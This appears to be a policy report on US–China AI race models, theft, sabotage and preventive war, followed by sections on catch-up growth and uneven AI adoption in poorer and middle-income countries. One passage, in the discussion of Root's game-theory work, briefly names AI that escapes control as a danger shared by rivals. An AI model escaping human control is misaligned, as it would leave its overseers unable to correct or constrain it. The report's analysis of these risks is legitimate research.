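The model tracks only the gap between the two countries' technology levels, so it can't distinguish a follower that stays eight months behind from one that never reaches the leader's present level. Suppose the logarithm of each country's technology grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader eight months later. The gap then obeys the model's first equation with a positive *λx* and no help from deployment. The model would count this follower as having lost for good, even though it would get each of the leader's capabilities eight months after the leader did.

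### The limits Sytsma acknowledges

Sytsma describes the model as deliberately simple. Its parameters never change, for example, though copying may become more rewarding as a gap widens. If catching up got easier as the gap grew, many of the leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI always does what its owners want.

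The assumption that AI can replace any worker makes deployment especially powerful, because human labour never becomes a bottleneck. In an appendix, Sytsma instead treats AI and people as imperfect substitutes. Deployment then adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but a decisive advantage remains possible. How much this new assumption matters depends on how far each country has already deployed AI.

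The model also leaves out trade, which may be a larger omission. Both countries make the same single product, and neither sells AI services to the other. A leader that sells its AI abroad raises its customers' incomes as well as its own, and a follower that can buy cheap AI services has less reason to build everything itself. But the leader could cut off a customer that depended on it, as the United States has done with some chips.

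The model also has no alliances or third countries, and a gap in income is not the same as a gap in power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. A poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one, as the Soviet Union did with its first few bombs.

### Theft and sabotage

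A follower that expects to fall ever further behind may go beyond economic policy. China in particular would find full-stack denial hard, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

Stealing the leader's best model would shrink the technology gap at once but would not change *λx*. If the gap grows by itself at a rate of 0.5 a year, a theft that removes three-quarters of it gains the follower less than three years. To keep the gap constant, the follower would have to remove about 39 percent of it every year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived. In this model, that would require spies to succeed repeatedly. Leaders also worry about losing their place, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer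 AGI if China builds it first.

A follower could also sabotage the leader's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on such sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI, and the threat of this would keep any state from trying. The methods range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks as a last resort.

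Sabotage may stop working when the follower most needs it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a large AI project could use so many AI systems to fix its software that even a powerful state would struggle to break in. Better surveillance could also expose saboteurs. Both defences improve with the leader's AI, so a follower that relies on sabotage has a reason to use it early.

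*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the United States and China as players in a series of simple games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. The possibility of superweapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much each government fears those dangers compared with losing.

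### Preventive war

States that feared being overtaken have sometimes started wars while they still had a chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen easily over AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

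A government can count missiles more easily than it can judge a secret AI model, so each side may have a different idea of who is ahead, which adds to the danger. A crisis over Taiwan could also turn into a war more easily if both sides thought the future of AI depended on the island's chip factories.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. In terms of Sytsma's model, the leader has the stronger motive to attack if its lead is about to fade, and the follower does if that lead is about to become permanent, so convergence is not necessarily safer.

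Sytsma warns that by the time a follower is certain a decisive advantage is forming, it may be too late to respond. The report recommends no particular policy, but this finding could encourage an attack. A government that applied it to air strikes would want to attack before it knew whether the lead would last. Yet even in simulations that assume self-reinforcing technology most of the time, almost half the runs never reached a 100-fold gap. Such a government could easily start a war over a lead that would have faded or stayed small.

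Other researchers look for ways to make the follower less afraid. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Company promises alone might not be enough, because Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go program as a sign of American state power.

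Patell and Guest give two reasons rivals might not believe American promises. The penalties for breaking a promise might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. And a future government might not want what the present one wants, especially once domination was within reach. It would help if the United States could make it very difficult for itself to attack, but some of the methods they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

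A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. A rival that expects the American lead to be temporary also needs to trust the promise only until it catches up.

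## Countries without a leading AI developer

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, and RAND's model of two rivals doesn't cover them. They now get new AI tools within months but use them much less than rich countries do. If AI makes the richest economies grow much faster, even a fixed delay in adopting it could leave other countries far behind in income.

### The detachment window

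In 1800 Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, argues that AI could widen such gaps again. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies and that poorer countries get the same boost some years later. Under these assumptions, the income gap widens while the leaders' growth accelerates, even if the delay stays the same. The essay calls this period the detachment window.

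Suppose a country follows the leader's path exactly, ten years behind. If the leader grows 2 percent a year, it is 1.22 times as rich as the follower (1.02¹⁰). If it grows 18 percent a year, it is 5.2 times as rich (1.18¹⁰).

The delay arises because firms automate a task only when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the essay's technical note, gives the formula

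*D* = *h* log₂ *R*

where *D* is the delay in years, *h* is how many years machine costs take to halve, and *R* is how much worse the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If *R* is 10 and costs halve every three years, the delay is ten years.

In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000. The delay would be shorter if the worker in Lilongwe produces less than the one in Seattle, because each unit of output then costs more in wages.

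In the main scenario, the leading economies automate everything within 15 years and then grow 18 percent a year. The followers are the low- and middle-income countries except China, with 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. The gap widens until year 25, when the followers also have the full growth boost. By then, their average income is a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The essay puts the detachment window at 15 years, while the technical note counts all 25.

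Countries that did not adopt AI immediately would still be much better off than they are today. By the scenario's numbers, their average income would rise to about $22,000 by year 25, compared with about $108,000 with immediate adoption.

### How much depends on the growth rate

The 18 percent comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can replace all workers and the economy reinvests 56 percent of its output. Latham-Proença uses the figure as a benchmark, not a forecast. The final gap is *e*^(*BD*), where *B* is the boost to yearly growth, so other assumptions are easy to test. The table starts from growth of 2 percent without AI and keeps the delay, *D*, at ten years.

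| Effect of AI on the leading economies | Their yearly growth | Income gap caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half a percentage point | 2.5% | 1.05 times |
| AI experts' forecast for 2050 if progress is rapid | 5% | 1.3 times |
| Automates half of the tasks people now do | 7.7% | 1.8 times |
| Automates three-quarters | 12.1% | 2.7 times |
| Automates all of them | 18% | 5.0 times |
| "Explosive" growth | 30% | 16 times |

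The first row is slightly above the "modest" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which runs to 2030. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho) mentions forecasts of growth of more than 30 percent a year and contrasts them with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent to American GDP over a decade. By that estimate, a ten-year delay would cost a poor country less than 2 percent of its income.

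The argument is sound, but a fivefold gap requires machines to take over nearly all work, including cooking and construction. The essay concedes that its main point matters much less if robots can't do physical work. Poor countries could then specialise in that work and sell the results abroad.

The ten-year delay is also a rough estimate. Computers, mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poor countries use such technologies less. But the formula implies that faster progress shortens the delay. If machine costs halved every 18 months, the delay would be five years, and the final gap would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold.

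A bigger problem is the assumption that poor countries eventually automate as much as rich ones. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, pointed out that many countries have not fully adopted electricity or computers. If poor countries stopped after automating half of the tasks people now do, while rich ones automated everything, the income gap would double about every seven years without limit. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic.

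### Access in months, uneven use

AI has reached poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), these countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries, electricity 40 years after and the internet 20 years after. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

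Although middle-income countries generated half the traffic, use per person was roughly four times as high in high-income countries, because middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people and high-income countries about a sixth. By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT. In middle-income countries the average was 5.8 percent for the richer half of the group and 4.7 percent for the poorer half, and in low-income countries it was just 0.7 percent. The gap is wider when measured across whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online.

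Microsoft uses anonymised data from its own products to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. The figures below for late 2025 come from Microsoft, those for the first quarter of 2026 from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft calls developed countries the "North" and developing countries the "South".

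| Period | North | South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Measured in percentage points, the divide was widening, as headlines about these reports said, but the ratio hardly changed. In the second quarter, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South.

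Differences between individual countries are larger, and the leading developers' home countries do not have the highest adoption rates. In the second quarter, 64.3 percent of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 40.6 percent in South Korea, 33.0 percent in the United States and 24.7 percent in Japan. The Thai news site RYT9 reports 13.4 percent for Thailand and 73.3 percent for the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. The Emirates' first-quarter figure was 70.1 percent, according to 凤凰网. The higher second-quarter figure is consistent with *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), which reports that the Emirates had increased their lead over Singapore.

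These are counts of people, so they don't show how much each person uses AI. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 comes closer, because it reports each country's share of Claude use. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as would be expected from its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Claude is only one product and is relatively popular with programmers, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap in overall AI use.

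Surveys of businesses suggest a smaller gap. The World Bank found that one in five small firms in six developing economies used AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share, though mostly to search for information, write and translate. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, which leaves out the small farms and street traders that employ much of the workforce in poor countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026) reports that 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses.

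In a survey for the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, about two-thirds of respondents in less developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. Whether they do will depend partly on things AI companies don't control.

### Electricity, skills, language and price

Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank. About 900 million people in the region are offline. Nearly 90% of ten-year-olds there can't read a simple text, so a text-based chatbot is of little use to them.

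AI models also work less well in many languages than in English. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that progress in other languages is helping some countries catch up, especially in Asia. Japan, Microsoft's main example, saw its share of users grow by about a tenth in the second quarter. Smaller languages have much less training text.

Chatbots have free versions, but heavier use costs money. A subscription at $20 a month would take about 6 percent of an annual income of $4,200. Agents that work for hours cost far more, and their price is no lower for customers in poor countries. The expense matters most for research, where a laboratory might want to run many agents at once.

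Few poorer countries could run large models at home. High-income countries host 77 percent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, upper-middle-income countries 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. *AI’s Economic Winners*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites these World Bank figures. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and only 5 percent of its facilities are ready for AI.

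A country can use AI without having its own data centres, since people can reach models abroad over the internet. But it needs them to keep sensitive data at home or to be sure that nobody can cut off its access.

### Who may use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it feared that attackers would use the model. According to CFR, the organisations were to test and improve cyber defences and share what they learned. About nine weeks later, the public got Claude Fable 5, which was similarly strong.

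Even a nine-week lag can matter a great deal in computer security. The selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their software before others had a comparable tool. Outsiders who used the same software also benefited if they installed the updates, but a government whose tax system ran on software that nobody else used did not. Anthropic still doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, so countries outside the chosen group can't assume that the wait will always be short.

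The cryptography announcement in December 2026 showed that a country's access can depend on its alliances as well as its income. Britain, a close American ally, got a classified briefing, while most governments had only the public statements.

Governments also decide where chips can be exported. Exporters now need an American licence to send them to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. These five countries could lose computing power because of a dispute between two others.

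Open-weight models give a country some protection against losing access, because nobody can take back a file it has already downloaded. Developers can also adapt them to local languages, as they did for Latin America's Latam-GPT and South-East Asia's SEA-LION. But a very large model needs expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A country that relied on such a model would also still trail the American frontier.

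Most people outside China still use American models. A RAND study of visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries, cited by CFR, found that American models received 93 percent of visits in August 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, the Chinese share rose to 13 percent within two months, then settled at about 6 percent. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that DeepSeek became more popular in Africa in late 2025. Counts of website visits omit models that people run on their own machines, so they understate the use of Chinese open-weight models.

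Countries that rely on open Chinese models also depend on decisions made abroad, because Chinese companies can delay or stop releasing them. In August, for example, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Help where experts are scarce

The World Bank is much more hopeful than Coefficient Giving. It argues that AI can supply medical, teaching and agricultural expertise that poor countries lack, and so do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". A useful AI tool can reach a clinic in months, much sooner than the generation it takes to train enough specialists.

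Several field projects support this:

- In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori taught mathematics by text message on basic phones. Pupils gained nearly a full extra year of learning, for as little as $5 each.
- In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images let clinics screen 40 percent more patients a day for eye disease caused by diabetes.
- In the Indian state of Telangana, better weather forecasts led some farmers to invest up to a third more, while others saved as much as $560.

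None of these projects required the country to have a frontier developer. A simple tool on an old phone may help a village school more than the latest model would, and being a year behind the frontier makes little difference for such uses.

Other results are less encouraging. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 percent, while weaker ones did about 8 percent worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems. AI advice seems to help most when the recipient can judge which parts to follow.

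Better tools don't always improve outcomes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but their patients did not clearly recover better. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

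Today's AI can do less of the work in poor economies than in rich ones, and the World Bank and Coefficient Giving draw opposite conclusions from this. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones. It also estimates that AI could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. The World Bank sees the low automation risk as protection. Coefficient Giving points out that a country that relies on farming and mining also has less work that today's AI can speed up, so its economy will grow less.

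Both can be right, since a child in Ghana can learn more mathematics while the income gap with America widens. National income is also a poor measure of the value of a better diagnosis. But the World Bank warns that AI threatens the call-centre and software jobs that have helped some countries grow richer, and better schools and clinics would not by themselves replace those jobs.

### What middle powers have tried

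Several countries that are neither very poor nor leading developers are spending heavily on AI. The Gulf states offer land, energy and money for data centres. Saudi Arabia has announced a $100 billion programme called Project Transcendence, and in November 2025 the United Arab Emirates was building a giant data centre with American partners. That month, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to one company in each country. Both countries now rank among the top 25 for AI development and computing capacity, and the Emirates have built their own AI models, called Falcon.

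The strategy has given the Gulf states more computing power, but they still need American permission for the chips. The strategy also exposes them to regional conflict. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Iran tried to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised energy costs and disrupted supplies of the helium that chipmakers use. The Emirates' high rate of AI use is probably due more to fast internet, training and a rich, mostly working-age population than to data centres. Singapore ranks second in AI use without comparable energy or land.

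South Korea is paying domestic companies to develop national models. It chose five teams in 2025 and planned to drop the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision showed how hard it is to build a competitive model without foreign components. South Korea had the largest increase in AI use of any country in the second quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence about the national models, because many Koreans use American chatbots.

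CFR says Europe hopes to be a "smart second mover" that gains from using AI in industry and health care. Nearly half of working-age people in France, Ireland and Norway use generative AI, well above the American share. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used it significantly. Romania's rate of business use is an eighth of Denmark's.

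Europe has delivered less computing power than it has promised. Its JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and is also used for research outside AI. The European Commission has proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Even Mistral, the best-known European AI developer, was more than a year behind the frontier in April 2026.

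India's main achievement is the public digital identity and payment systems it built before the AI boom. They reach most of the population, and AI services can use them. Sarvam AI has built models from scratch for Indian languages. But India has very little data-centre capacity for its size and needs to modernise its power grid. Its large supply of engineers could help AI spread, as Ding's theory would predict, although AI threatens some of the software services they sell.

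None of these strategies has produced a frontier model. They have done more to secure some computing power or to increase the use of AI, and much of that increase has come through foreign products. For most countries, the World Bank recommends buying from several foreign suppliers and designing systems so that one model can replace another. This costs far less than building a national model and protects a country if one company raises its prices or cuts off access. It offers less protection if all the strongest models come from one country and that country's government restricts them.

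Countries have more bargaining power if they supply something the leaders need, as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea do for AI chips. Japan produces about 90 percent of two materials essential for making chips. The United States and China are both trying to reduce their dependence on such suppliers, but CFR expects this to take years.
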